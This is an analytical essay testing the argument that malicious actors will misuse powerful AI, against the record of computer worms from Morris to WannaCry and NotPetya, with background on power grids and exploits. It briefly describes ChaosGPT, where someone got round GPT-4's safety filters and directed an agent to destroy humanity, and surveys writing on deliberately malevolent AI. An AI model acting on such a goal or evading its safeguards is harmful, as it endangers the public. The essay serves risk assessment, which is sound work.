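# Malicious actors and powerful AI: what malware and attacks on power grids show

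## The argument from past misuse to powerful AI

Malicious use of AI means its use by people who want to do harm, or who accept harm in pursuit of another goal. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, lists it as a risk alongside malfunctions and "systemic" risks such as effects on jobs. Much of the worry about malicious use rests on an analogy with older technology. People have written destructive software since the 1980s, and people have hacked and sabotaged power grids. The argument is that the same sort of people will use AI once it is useful to them.

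Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people want to destroy, or will accept destruction as the cost of another aim.
2. Such people have used the tools they could get.
3. Advanced AI will put stronger tools within their reach.
4. So some of them will use AI destructively, unless someone limits their access to it, what it can do, or the effect of what they do with it.

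Call anyone who fits the opening premise a malicious actor, whether a lone person, a group or a state.

The conclusion "Some of them will use AI destructively" is weaker than it looks, because it would be true even if only one teenager used a chatbot to help wreck a school website. An argument for catastrophe also needs a claim about how much damage one person could do. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes such a claim in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post of May 2023. He writes that people who would like to kill on a vast scale do limited harm today because they are rare and because individuals generally lack the means. A public recipe for a destructive AI would give these people the means, even though they would still be rare.

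The chance that someone does something terrible rises with the number of people who have the means, even if each person is no more likely to do it. If *n* people have the means and each decides independently to act with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is about one in a thousand for a thousand people and above 99.99 per cent for ten million. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is a general form of this argument. The calculation makes the strong assumption that everyone who tries succeeds.

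### What past cases can test

Researchers can check the premises about motive and tools against incident reports and court records. Hardly anyone disputes these premises in their simplest form, so the interesting questions are how often people misuse technology and how far they go. If someone who wrote a malicious program could have made it erase every disk it reached but chose not to, the case is evidence that people misuse technology, but it weakens the claim that they do as much damage as they can.

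The record is also incomplete because it covers only people who acted, and mostly those who had some success. It leaves out people who wanted to act but lacked the skill, and AI might help these people most.

The argument also depends on who did the damage. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, AI researcher Richard Ngo points out that people usually discuss biological weapons as something terrorists might build with a freely released AI, though militaries have probably built most of the worst ones. If states have done the worst things with past technology, history supports forecasts of misuse by lone individuals less than it seems to.

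Finding out whether AI will put stronger tools within malicious actors' reach requires reports of attacks in which people used AI, and measurements of uplift, the extra ability someone gains from access to a model. Old computer viruses cannot settle the question. The evidence is growing but indirect. Bengio and colleagues report more signs of AI use in real cyberattacks, drawn from AI companies' own security analyses. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons, though the tests did not show that they would.

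The "unless" in the conclusion can be partly tested against the record of attempts to limit earlier technologies. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a "Misuse Chain" with several points for intervention. Developers or governments can restrict a capability or who gets it, defenders can reduce the harm once misuse has happened, and courts can punish it afterwards. Capability here includes things other than AI, such as the ingredients someone needs before a toxin design can hurt anyone. Because restrictions may reduce honest use more than misuse, the paper recommends restricting capabilities only where other measures fall short, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can be targeted.

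### Using a safe model for harm, and making a harmful one

The argument covers two threats that call for different defences. In the first, someone does harm with a model that works as its developers intended. In the second, someone deliberately trains a harmful model from scratch, alters another developer's model to make it harmful, or releases a harmful model that its developers had contained.

AI researchers call a system "aligned", in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Alignment in this sense does not prevent misuse and may even increase it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that an aligned system will work towards terrible ends if its users have them. A system that ignored instructions would be of little use to a would-be dictator. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the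 risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle.

Still, a careful developer can do a lot to limit misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan: monitor what users do, restrict dangerous abilities to vetted users, guard the model against theft, and train it to refuse harmful requests.

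None of this helps when the developer is the malicious actor. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user instructing an AI to cause harm "against the intent of the developer". Taken literally, this definition excludes a group that trains its own model for sabotage. The group's model isn't misaligned either, since it does what its developer wants. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are not exhaustive, and a company's safety plan will naturally concentrate on its own models. But Bengio worries about malicious developers too, and writes that even if people knew how to build safe superintelligent AI, it is unclear how they would prevent others from building a dangerous one. *AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) considers a worse scenario, in which safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) is much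 harder to build than unsafe AGI. In that case, a very large number of people might be able to build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one.

ChaosGPT is a small early example of AI misuse. About a month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, someone got round its safety filters, turned it into an autonomous agent and instructed it to destroy humanity. The agent looked up nuclear weapons and posted some tweets. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) presents it as a glimpse of what more capable versions might do, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *polluting the agentic commons* treats it as a sign that people will release harmful agents "just because". That seems right about motive, though the project may have been a joke. ChaosGPT is very weak evidence about capability, because it could not plan far ahead or hack anything.

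### Early statements, 2015 to 2018

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, a 2015 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, sorts dangerous systems by when they become dangerous (before or after deployment) and by whether the cause is someone's intent, a mistake, the environment, or the system's own development. Most writing on AI safety at the time concerned design mistakes, but Yampolskiy considered deliberately malevolent AI the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can introduce every other fault on purpose. The taxonomy groups a hacked AI with a safe AI that someone has ordered to break the law, since both become dangerous after deployment. It is better to separate these two cases when judging what a careful developer can prevent.

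A year later Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, asked who might want to build a malevolent AI. They borrowed the habit of computer security researchers, who publish attacks so that others can defend against them, though they left out details that might help a malefactor. Their main analogy is with malicious software: people produce it on purpose today, so people will produce hazardous intelligent systems on purpose later. They name eleven kinds of candidate:

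- militaries, governments and corporations;
- villains seeking to take over the world, criminals, and "black hats", meaning malicious hackers;
- doomsday cults, psychopaths who want a place in the history books, and depressed people seeking "suicide by AI";
- people who deny that AI is risky and set out to prove it, and unethical AI safety researchers who need a problem to justify their funding.

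Pistono and Yampolskiy call their list far from comprehensive, and they offer no evidence of how common such people are or how many have the skill. Few of the candidates want destruction for its own sake. Most want power, money or attention and would put up with the damage, so the argument's opening premise has to include people who accept destruction as well as those who seek it.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues made the claim more precise in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. The 26 authors included Yampolskiy, and also Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later helped found the AI company Anthropic. They looked about five years ahead and left out accidents and indirect harms such as mass unemployment. They expected AI to expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of attacks.

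AI would expand these attacks by reducing the skilled labour they require. Attackers usually have to choose between reaching many victims and attacking each one well. Spear phishing, in which a swindler studies one victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague, works better than mass-mailed fraud but takes skilled labour. If software does the research and writing, one person can send a million tailored messages, and people without the skill can send them too. Observers can check whether this happens, which makes the claim more useful than "bad people will use AI".

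In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed offensive use of AI beyond experiments by security researchers looking for flaws to fix. They cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62 per cent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within twelve months. Their examples of what sophisticated attackers could already do without AI were a computer worm and an attack on Ukraine's power grid.

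### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen harm

Whether a past case of harm supports the argument depends on what the person who caused it intended or foresaw. A man burning leaves in his garden, for example, may light the fire to burn down his neighbour's fence, in which case he intends the harm. He may only want to get rid of the leaves but know that the smoke will ruin the neighbour's washing, in which case he foresees the harm and accepts it. Or an ember may drift onto a shed two gardens away and set it alight, which he neither intended nor foresaw.

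The arsonist and the man who shrugs at the washing both count as malicious actors here, though to different degrees. The burnt shed is an accident, so it is evidence about how easily sheds burn but not about what people want. Shah and colleagues describe an equivalent accident with AI, in which an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance, and causes an outage.

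A single event can have intended, foreseen and unforeseen effects. Someone who releases a self-copying program may intend it to spread, foresee some nuisance, and have no idea that it will shut down a hospital. Investigators can rarely tell these apart from the damage alone, so they rely heavily on confessions, court records and the program's code.

### How a power grid works

A grid can store only a small share of its electricity, so it has to deliver power almost as soon as power stations, wind farms and solar farms generate it. Transformers first raise the voltage to reduce the energy lost over long distances. For the same power, ten times the voltage means a tenth of the current. The heat lost in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, so the loss falls to a hundredth. High-voltage transmission lines carry the power across country in a mesh, which usually gives it more than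 one route. These lines meet at substations, where transformers lower the voltage again. Distribution lines then carry the power to streets and houses, mostly branching like a tree.

Circuit breakers, which are switches that can interrupt very large currents, are installed throughout the power grid. When a branch falls across a line and the current surges, a protective relay detects the surge and opens the breaker within a fraction of a second. This cuts off the faulty section and protects the rest of the grid.

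Operators monitor power lines on screens in control rooms, often far away, and can open or close many of the breakers remotely. The computers and networks that let them do this make up an industrial control system. Such systems often include programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that directly operate a machine or process, such as a pump or a turbine. An intruder who gets into a power company's control system may be able to cut off a town's electricity, whereas access to its office network lets them read email and delete files.

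Most outages are local because most faults happen on distribution lines, where a fault affects only the customers beyond it. Trees, storms, animals and careless digging cause these faults. Most outages are also short, because many faults clear themselves and automatic switches restore the power within seconds. Engineers plan the transmission network so that it can lose any single major component without cutting customers off. If generation suddenly falls short of demand, automatic equipment disconnects some customers to keep the power on for the rest.

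A very large blackout therefore generally requires several failures at once. In the accidental blackout of August 2003, some 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power after lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while a software fault kept the control-room alarms from sounding. As each line went out, its load shifted to other lines and overloaded them in turn. How long an outage lasts depends largely on whether equipment is switched off or broken. Operators can close an open breaker again, by hand if necessary, but a broken machine needs repair or replacement.

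### Malware, exploits and patches

Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take over computers without their owners' consent. A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to another. (A virus, in the strict sense, attaches itself to a program or file and usually waits for somebody to open it.) How a worm spreads doesn't determine what it does on arrival. Some worms only spread, while data-damaging worms also encrypt, wipe or corrupt the files they find.

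Malware generally gets into a machine without permission either through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that weakens its security, or because someone is tricked into letting it in. An exploit is the code or method that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is the software maker's repair. If the maker has not yet issued a patch, the vulnerability is called a zero-day, and even a careful owner has nothing to install.

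A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. Many owners take weeks or years to install one, some because they do not hear about it and others because they cannot stop a hospital scanner or a production line for the update. Releasing a patch can even put these owners at greater risk for a while, because attackers can compare the old software with the new to find the flaw.

Worms spread quickly during that delay. A worm that doubled the number of machines it infected every hour would go from one computer to more than a million in twenty hours. Its author would not need to do anything more, and often would have no way to recall it. The growth slows only when the worm runs short of vulnerable machines or defenders block its route to them.

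## Computer worms written by individuals, 1988 to 2008

The first worm to disrupt much of the internet spread out of its author's control within hours. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread between machines through security flaws and guessed passwords. According to the federal appeals court that later heard his case, he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was. He meant the worm to use too little computing time to be noticed, so he had it check each machine for an existing copy before installing another. An administrator could have defeated that check by making a clean machine report that it already had the worm, so Morris had the worm ignore one such report in seven. That proved far too many, and machines filled up with copies and stopped working. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for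 killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

The Morris worm is usually said to have reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, but that figure began as a guess. The worm destroyed no files. A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He intended to break into other people's computers but apparently didn't foresee that he would disable them. He was therefore reckless, but his case is poor evidence that people want to destroy things.

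### From Melissa to Sasser

Melissa appeared in March 1999 and spread by email. When someone opened the attached document, the worm mailed itself to the first fifty people in the victim's address book. It reached roughly 100,000 machines and overloaded mail servers, but had no code for destroying data. Its author, a New Jersey programmer named David Smith, maintained that the damage was accidental. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), leaves open whether that is true. Smith pleaded guilty, admitted to causing more than $80 million of damage, and went to prison for 20 months.

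ILOVEYOU, in May 2000, spread much further and was much more destructive. It arrived as an email attachment disguised as a love letter, reached about 50 million machines, corrupted documents beyond recovery and sent passwords back to its author. Later variants wiped whole hard drives. Police traced the original to Onel de Guzman, a computing student in Manila, but prosecutors dropped the case because the Philippines had no law against what he had done.

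Halstead and Righetti list de Guzman's aim, with a question mark, as broad destruction or a wish to prove his skill. About twenty years after the worm's release, he told the journalist Geoff White that he had wanted other people's passwords so that he could get online for free, and that he had not expected the worm to spread around the world. This account is self-serving, but it fits the password-stealing code and a thesis proposal on the same subject that his college had rejected. It doesn't explain why the worm also ruined people's files, which didn't help it steal passwords, so he at least accepted that damage.

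The SQL Slammer worm spread in January 2003 without any action by users. It fit in a single network packet and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which Microsoft had issued a patch six months earlier. It infected at least 75,000 machines, 90 per cent of them within ten minutes. It had no destructive payload (the part of malware that does the attacker's work once it is inside), but its traffic alone knocked out cash machines and a safety display at an Ohio nuclear plant that was already shut down. Its author and aim are unknown.

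Sasser followed in the spring of 2004 and infected between 500,000 and a million Windows machines, again without any action by their users. A properly configured firewall or a patch that Microsoft had already released would stop it. Acquaintances of the author, a German teenager named Sven Jaschan, turned him in after Microsoft offered a reward. The authorities suspected that he wanted to show what he could do. A court gave him a suspended sentence of 21 months, and a security company hired him.

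Sasser is the most informative of these cases for the argument about destruction. The flaw Jaschan used gave his worm system-level privileges, the highest on a Windows machine, so he could have made it erase the disk of every computer it reached, but he only made it spread. It still caused serious disruption, because many companies shut down their systems to cope with the traffic.

### Seventeen major worms

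Five famous cases may not be typical. Halstead and Righetti took a longer list from Johansmeyer's *Perception Shapes Reality* (2024), a paper about the cyber insurance market. It includes attacks that affected a significant number of companies and caused damage that a public source put above $800 million. Twenty-one attacks between 1998 and 2023 qualified, and 17 of them were worms. Only four of the worms were data-damaging: ILOVEYOU, SirCam (2001), and WannaCry and NotPetya, which states released in 2017. SirCam is a marginal case because a bug kept its destructive code from working in practice.

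Halstead and Righetti then went through news reports, court cases and technical write-ups to find out what the worms' writers wanted. The table below counts their entries by aim. Some worms appear in two rows because the evidence fits more than one aim.

| Aim | Clear cases | Possible cases |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 4 | 2 |
| Damage to a chosen target | 2 | 2 |
| Broad destruction | 0 | 4 |
| Proof of skill | 0 | 2 |
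| Unknown | 5 | – |

About a quarter of the worms clearly had a financial motive, about a quarter may have been attempts at broad destruction, 12 per cent seem to have been displays of skill, and the motive for about 30 per cent is unknown. The most important finding is that broad destruction is not the established aim of any major worm in 25 years. The four possible cases include Melissa, whose author denied that aim, and Sasser, which had no destructive payload.

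Halstead and Righetti argue that the five unexplained worms were probably meant either to destroy or to show off, since there was no obvious way to make money from them. That conclusion seems premature, because some could also have been experiments that got loose, like Morris's. Two of the five, Klez and Swen, also disabled antivirus software, which would have helped someone who planned to use the machines later.

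It is also not certain that individuals wrote all of these worms. Thirteen of the 17 date from 1999 to 2004, and Halstead and Righetti classify the perpetrator without a question mark in only four of those: Smith, de Guzman, Jaschan, and a group of Indian hackers who released the Yaha worm to retaliate against Pakistani hackers for defacing Indian websites. Lone amateurs probably wrote several of the others, but that is a judgement based on style and circumstance.

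The list also leaves out some malware that destroyed data. It excludes viruses in the strict sense, so it omits CIH, also called Chernobyl, which a Taiwanese student named Chen Ing-hau wrote in 1998. On a set date, CIH overwrote data on the hard disk and, on some machines, the chip needed to start the computer. Chen reportedly wanted to embarrass antivirus companies that oversold their products. The $800 million threshold also excludes Witty, a worm of March 2004 that infected only about 12,000 machines but steadily overwrote their disks with junk data. Its author is unknown. Some people did write and release destructive code, but this doesn't seem to have been the usual case.

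### Why nobody trusts the damage figures

Johansmeyer's *Surprising stats: the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* puts the total losses from 21 events at $310.4 billion in 2023 dollars, about 93 per cent of it between 1998 and 2008. Two email worms, SoBig (2003) and MyDoom (2004), account for more than $65 billion each. MyDoom's author wanted a network of hijacked computers to use in attacks on particular companies.

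Johansmeyer acknowledges that many such numbers come from popular media sites and corporate blogs, with almost no explanation of method, and that some probably repeat each other. An update in *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 93 estimates from 20 sources for 24 events. Ten of the events have either a single estimate or several copies of the same one.

Johansmeyer tends to choose the higher estimates. For Melissa, he discards the FBI's figure of $80 million as an outlier and settles on $1.3 billion. Many of the largest numbers come from a security firm called Mi2g, whose model outsiders could not inspect. Johansmeyer considers Mi2g credible and treats other experts' criticism of the firm as a point in its favour, which is an odd argument. Halstead and Righetti think its estimates are badly inflated, and they cite an earlier study's observation that large numbers brought the firm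 customers and press coverage. For SoBig alone, witnesses and documents at a 2003 congressional hearing gave damage figures from $500 million to $30 billion.

Exaggerated damage estimates don't weaken Johansmeyer's argument that cyber catastrophes cost far less than people fear, because lower true figures would strengthen it. They are a bigger problem for anyone using the list to count worms, because the estimates determine what gets on it. If the FBI was right that Melissa caused $80 million in damage in 1999, or about $180 million in 2025 money by Johansmeyer's own inflation adjustment, the worm did too little damage to be on the list.

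Halstead and Righetti's own appendix gives a reason to think the bias changed over time, although they say they found none and so treat the list as at least weak evidence of a falling trend. Mi2g's data imply that damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, whereas an annual survey of American organisations, which the FBI helped to run, showed 1.6-fold growth. If the survey is closer to the truth, Mi2g's exaggeration grew enormously in the years when the list is most crowded, and part of the later decline could be an artefact of Mi2g no longer publishing estimates.

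Counts of infected machines are more reliable, since other people made them and they don't depend on guesses about cost. In the figures that Halstead and Righetti collected, six worms released between 2000 and 2003 each infected more than a million machines. After 2008 no worm on the list did. The counts are rough (those for Storm Worm, in 2007, run from one million to 50 million), but the decline would disappear only if they were wrong by a very large factor, and all in the same direction. The newest entries in Johansmeyer's update also suggest a decline, since none is a worm. They are two ransomware attacks, a mass theft of data and a security company's faulty software update.

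### The people who wrote viruses

Court records cover only the malware writers whom the police caught. In the 1990s Sarah Gordon, an American researcher, sought out the others and questioned virus writers directly, in interviews and surveys. In *The Generic Virus Writer* (1994) she scored their moral reasoning on a scale from developmental psychology and found no single type. The adolescents and college students mostly reasoned about right and wrong much as others their age did. The adults who were still writing viruses scored lower than their peers. Former virus writers also seemed ordinary, and most had stopped because they were bored or busy.

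Gordon's subjects chose to talk to her, and people who enjoyed causing damage for its own sake may have been less willing to. Still, her results fit the court cases. Morris, de Guzman and Jaschan were all students or teenagers, and none of them seems to have made a career of causing damage.

Her later paper, *Virus Writers: The End of the Innocence?* (2000), describes a cycle in which virus writers "age out" and younger ones take their places. Police had started making arrests, and she asked what difference that would make. If the cycle had continued, a new group of teenagers should have been releasing worms on the scale of ILOVEYOU or Sasser in 2010, but that didn't happen.

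### Why the large worms stopped

Better defences are a large part of the explanation. Nine of the thirteen worms from 1999 to 2004 spread by email, though at least one of them also spread in other ways. Most of the nine relied on people opening attachments. Microsoft introduced a new spam filter in 2003 and reported a year later that it was catching more than 90 per cent of unwanted mail. Google now claims that its own filters catch more than 99.9 per cent.

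Worms that spread without email mostly infected machines whose owners had not installed an available patch. The patch for Code Red, which attacked web servers in 2001, had been out for a month when the worm appeared, and the patch for SQL Slammer had been out for six months. In 2003 Microsoft began issuing patches on a regular schedule, explicitly in response to worms. The next year it made automatic updating the default in Windows XP. According to Halstead and Righetti, the share of users with up-to-date machines rose from 5 per cent to 90 per cent. The same release turned on the built-in firewall by default, which would have stopped Sasser.

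Writing malware also took more work over time. In a 2018 study cited by Halstead and Righetti, Calleja and colleagues estimated the labour needed to write malware from the size of its source code. The average rose from about one person-month in 2000 to about ten in 2018. By the same method, ILOVEYOU took an estimated two person-weeks, Sasser two person-months and MyDoom eight.

These figures measure how much code people wrote rather than the least that would have worked. Professional criminals who expect to earn money from a program will build more into it, so the average could rise even if a crude worm were as easy to write as ever. The figures also leave out the hard part of making a modern worm, which is finding a flaw worth exploiting. That search may take months even if the finished program is short.

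Prosecution probably did less to deter amateurs. Smith was arrested within about a week of releasing Melissa, and ILOVEYOU still appeared the following year. Most people who wrote major worms were never caught, and some of those who were got off lightly. The threat of arrest seems to deter people who make a living from crime more. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it did arrest members of the DarkSide group after their attack on an American fuel pipeline caused a diplomatic incident. Another ransomware group, BlackMatter, has said that it avoids certain sectors for this reason.

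By 2003 people were also releasing worms for profit, to send spam or to attack organisations that fought spam. Storm Worm's makers, a Russian crime group, charged customers for attacks. But a worm isn't a very good tool for a criminal who wants ransoms. It hits thousands of small victims, each of whom he must negotiate with separately, and it may spread to computers in the country that shelters him. A targeted attack on one rich company avoids both problems and draws less attention.

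### Did they lose the ability or the motive?

Halstead and Righetti conclude that low-skilled attackers are still willing to launch big worms but no longer able to, and they judge it nearly certain that at least one hobbyist would release a data-damaging worm today if he could. Alternatively, motives may have changed because the people who might once have written worms found something better to do. If only a lack of ability holds people back, an AI tool that restores that ability should bring the worms back, but if motives changed, the effect could be much smaller.

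The timing fits fairly well with the explanation that individuals lost the ability to create major worms, rather than the interest. Sasser, in 2004, is the last major worm on the list by a lone author, and Microsoft tightened Windows security a few months later. The number of hackers also favours this explanation. Respondents to GovAI's survey estimated that there are about a million hobbyist hackers, so even if nearly all of them had lost interest in worms, a single hacker who was still interested and able could have released one.

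But profit-seeking worms had appeared by 2003, before the defences improved, so motives were already changing. People who want to show off their skills can now also do so legally. Apple, Google and Microsoft each pay something like tens of millions of dollars for reports of flaws in their software, and a gifted teenager can earn money and public credit for a discovery that might once have been used in a worm.

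Conficker is the best single test of the two readings, and it fits neither well. It appeared in November 2008, needed no action by users, ran with system-level privileges and infected about ten million machines. Microsoft had released a patch the month before. So four years after automatic updates became the default, an attacker could still take over millions of computers through a publicly known flaw. The defences had made worms harder to write but not impossible, and in principle a skilled person working alone could have used the same flaw.

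A Ukrainian criminal group used it to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that they could rent out or use for fraud. An early version of their worm avoided machines with a Ukrainian keyboard layout, presumably to avoid attention from the local police. The botnet grew so large that security companies and researchers around the world organised to fight it. Halstead and Righetti, drawing on the journalist Mark Bowden's account, report that it became "too hot to use". Apart from spreading some spam and fake antivirus software in the spring of 2009, it did little. Ukrainian police raided suspects in 2011, but no conviction for writing the worm is publicly known.

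The group therefore had control of some ten million computers, with privileges high enough to wipe them, but left them alone out of self-interest. Its members wanted money and did not want to be arrested, and mass destruction would have made arrest more likely without bringing in any money. These motives would not stop someone who wanted destruction for its own sake or didn't expect to be caught. Self-interest may explain why, as Halstead and Righetti note, no criminal group is known to have released a worm that it intended or expected to cause broad destruction, though some groups very likely had the skill between 1998 and 2008.

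Both readings are probably right, but about different people. Better defences shut out most of the amateurs, who had been willing to release worms fairly casually. The professionals could still do it, but had good reasons not to. The amateurs of 1999 to 2004 mostly showed that they were willing to release a program that would spread out of control and cause a great deal of trouble. ILOVEYOU is the only major worm of the period known to have destroyed data on a large scale, and its author seems to have been after free internet access. Few of these people deliberately destroyed data when they had the chance, so their record is weak evidence that a hobbyist would wipe millions of disks if an AI system gave him the means.

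In April 2017, hackers published powerful exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency, making them available to everyone at once. This was a better test, though not a perfect one, of who would use such an exploit if everyone had it. The two major worms that followed within months came from North Korea and Russia.

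## WannaCry and NotPetya, built on a stolen state exploit

The exploit in both worms came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Its analysts spent nearly a year finding a flaw in Microsoft Windows and writing code to exploit it. By 2012 at the latest, they were using the tool, EternalBlue, to spy on selected targets. *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a May 2017 Washington Post report reprinted in the Daily Herald, quotes a former employee who compared it to "fishing with dynamite". Early versions often crashed the target's computer, so a senior supervisor had to approve each use. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but the agency kept it secret for more than five years.

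EternalBlue attacked an old component of Windows that lets computers on a network share files. On many machines, anyone on the internet could reach that component. An attacker needed no password, and the victim did not have to open or click on anything. Once in, the attacker could run any program with system-level privileges. About 400 million computers ran a vulnerable version of Windows. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it needs no action by the user, gives high privileges and works on widely used software, which they take to mean software on more than ten million machines.

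In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools. In early 2017 the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April as working code, so anyone who wanted to use it could skip the year of work the NSA had put in.

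### WannaCry

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017, four weeks after the leak. It encrypted the files on each machine it reached and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin. It then searched the local network and random internet addresses for other vulnerable machines, and used EternalBlue to get into them. It infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's National Audit Office, puts the total at more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, while SC Magazine reported more than 300,000.

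American prosecutors have charged three North Koreans with making WannaCry, apparently to raise money for their government. But the attackers had no way to match a payment to a particular computer, and very few victims paid. Flaws in the code led Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the worm, to believe that it got out before its makers intended to release it.

The best-documented victim is the National Health Service (NHS) in England, which was not a specific target. The attack disrupted 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and infected computers at 595 general practices, according to Tripwire's summary of the audit. Hern (2017), reporting on the same audit for the Guardian, says that 19,500 medical appointments were cancelled and five hospitals had to divert ambulances. The health department had received a warning about cyberattacks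 on the NHS a year earlier, and the auditors thought basic IT security would have prevented the worst of the damage. WannaCry also hit Russia's interior ministry, tax offices in Brazil and the Spanish telephone company Telefónica.

The makers of WannaCry presumably wanted to collect ransoms, not to disrupt English ambulance services. But a worm that tries internet addresses at random will reach hospitals sooner or later, and people able to write one would have known that. Halstead and Righetti therefore class the severe economic harm as foreseen. If Hutchins is right, the timing was an accident, but the makers had still built a program that would do this kind of damage whenever they released it.

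### NotPetya

NotPetya followed on 27 June, 74 days after the leak. Sandworm, a Russian state hacking group that had also attacked Ukraine's power grid, had started building it in December 2016. The group broke into M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by about 80 per cent of Ukrainian firms, and used it to get inside those firms' networks. The worm then spread within each network but did not search the internet for new ones.

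NotPetya used EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit against machines without the patch. It could also take over patched machines by collecting passwords from the memory of infected computers and logging in with them. A company that had patched nearly everything could still lose most of its computers. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but this was probably a disguise, since there was no way to decrypt the files. In practice it was a wiper, malware meant to destroy data or disable machines.

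A Ukrainian official said that NotPetya wiped a tenth of the country's computers, half of them beyond recovery. It infected 90 per cent of the computers at one Ukrainian bank, 70 per cent at the post office and almost every Windows machine in a group of hospitals. The overall count is much less certain, because the usual figure of 500,000 infections in Ukraine comes from one anonymous expert, who extrapolated from the companies he had helped. Since about three quarters of known infections were in Ukraine, Halstead and Righetti infer a worldwide total of roughly 670,000.

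The worm reached the shipping company Maersk through a single computer in its Ukrainian operation that had M.E.Doc installed. It nearly wiped all of the company's data. One backup server in Ghana, which Maersk needed to rebuild its network, survived because a local power cut had taken it offline shortly before the attack. The worm also infected every Windows system in an American hospital network and hit many Russian companies.

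Sandworm's aim was to damage Ukraine, and Halstead and Righetti treat the harm to Russian companies as unforeseen. That is plausible, but it is harder to believe that Sandworm didn't foresee harm to other foreign companies. Anyone who chose M.E.Doc because most businesses in Ukraine used it would probably have realised that multinationals with Ukrainian offices used it too. Sandworm may have underestimated how far those companies' networks reached, or may not have cared.

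### What the attackers lacked

Both groups were building malware before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. In February 2017, security researchers found an early version of WannaCry that could not spread by itself. Three months later, a version that used EternalBlue had reached at least 100 countries. The exploit gave attackers access to millions of computers, with the privileges to do serious damage.

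The evidence from NotPetya is weaker. Sandworm may have had the NSA's tools by February, two months before everyone else, in which case the theft mattered more than the publication. Its worm could also spread through stolen passwords. Nobody knows how much smaller the attack would have been without EternalBlue.

Halstead and Righetti argue that developing an elite exploit is much harder than everything else involved in making such a worm. They suppose that one to five NSA analysts worked on EternalBlue for a year, or 12 to 60 person-months. For WannaCry they guess 3 to 25 person-months. These ranges overlap, so they support the claim only weakly, as Halstead and Righetti acknowledge. The timing is better evidence. No worm after Conficker in 2008 had made the list of major attacks until two did within eleven weeks of the leak.

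The leak may have given North Korea and Russia a better exploit than they could make themselves. Or they may already have had exploits this good but were saving them for espionage, because using an exploit in a worm reveals it to everyone and soon makes it useless. EternalBlue was already public and Microsoft had issued a patch, so they had little to lose by using it. Halstead and Righetti think Russia could probably make its own elite exploits but are more doubtful about North Korea.

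The leak also gave EternalBlue to every amateur hacker with an internet connection. No amateur is known to have released a major data-damaging worm with the NSA's exploits, although the Post reported that even a novice could use them to cause damage. Halstead and Righetti conclude that amateurs could not do the remaining work such a worm required in the few months before most machines had the patch. The many errors in WannaCry support this conclusion, because they suggest that the work was difficult even for a state's hackers.

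But the same thing would have happened if the amateurs who had the skill did not want to destroy anything. The one case of this kind is EternalRocks, a worm that appeared about a month after the leak. It used seven of the NSA's tools, while WannaCry used two, and some observers considered it more complex than WannaCry. It had no destructive payload, and its author, who remains unidentified, shut it down within weeks, after press coverage. Like the author of Sasser in 2004, this person or group could have done far more damage and chose not to. A single case cannot show how common such restraint was, but it does mean that lack of skill is not the whole explanation.

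### How much the worms cost

Halstead and Righetti found only one study, published in 2023 by Crosignani and colleagues, that estimates NotPetya's cost and explains its method. Crosignani's team added up the losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine that the worm hit directly, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared those companies' customers with similar firms whose suppliers were not hit, and estimated that the customers lost $7.3 billion in revenue. The total of $9.1 billion is about $12.4 billion in 2026 money.

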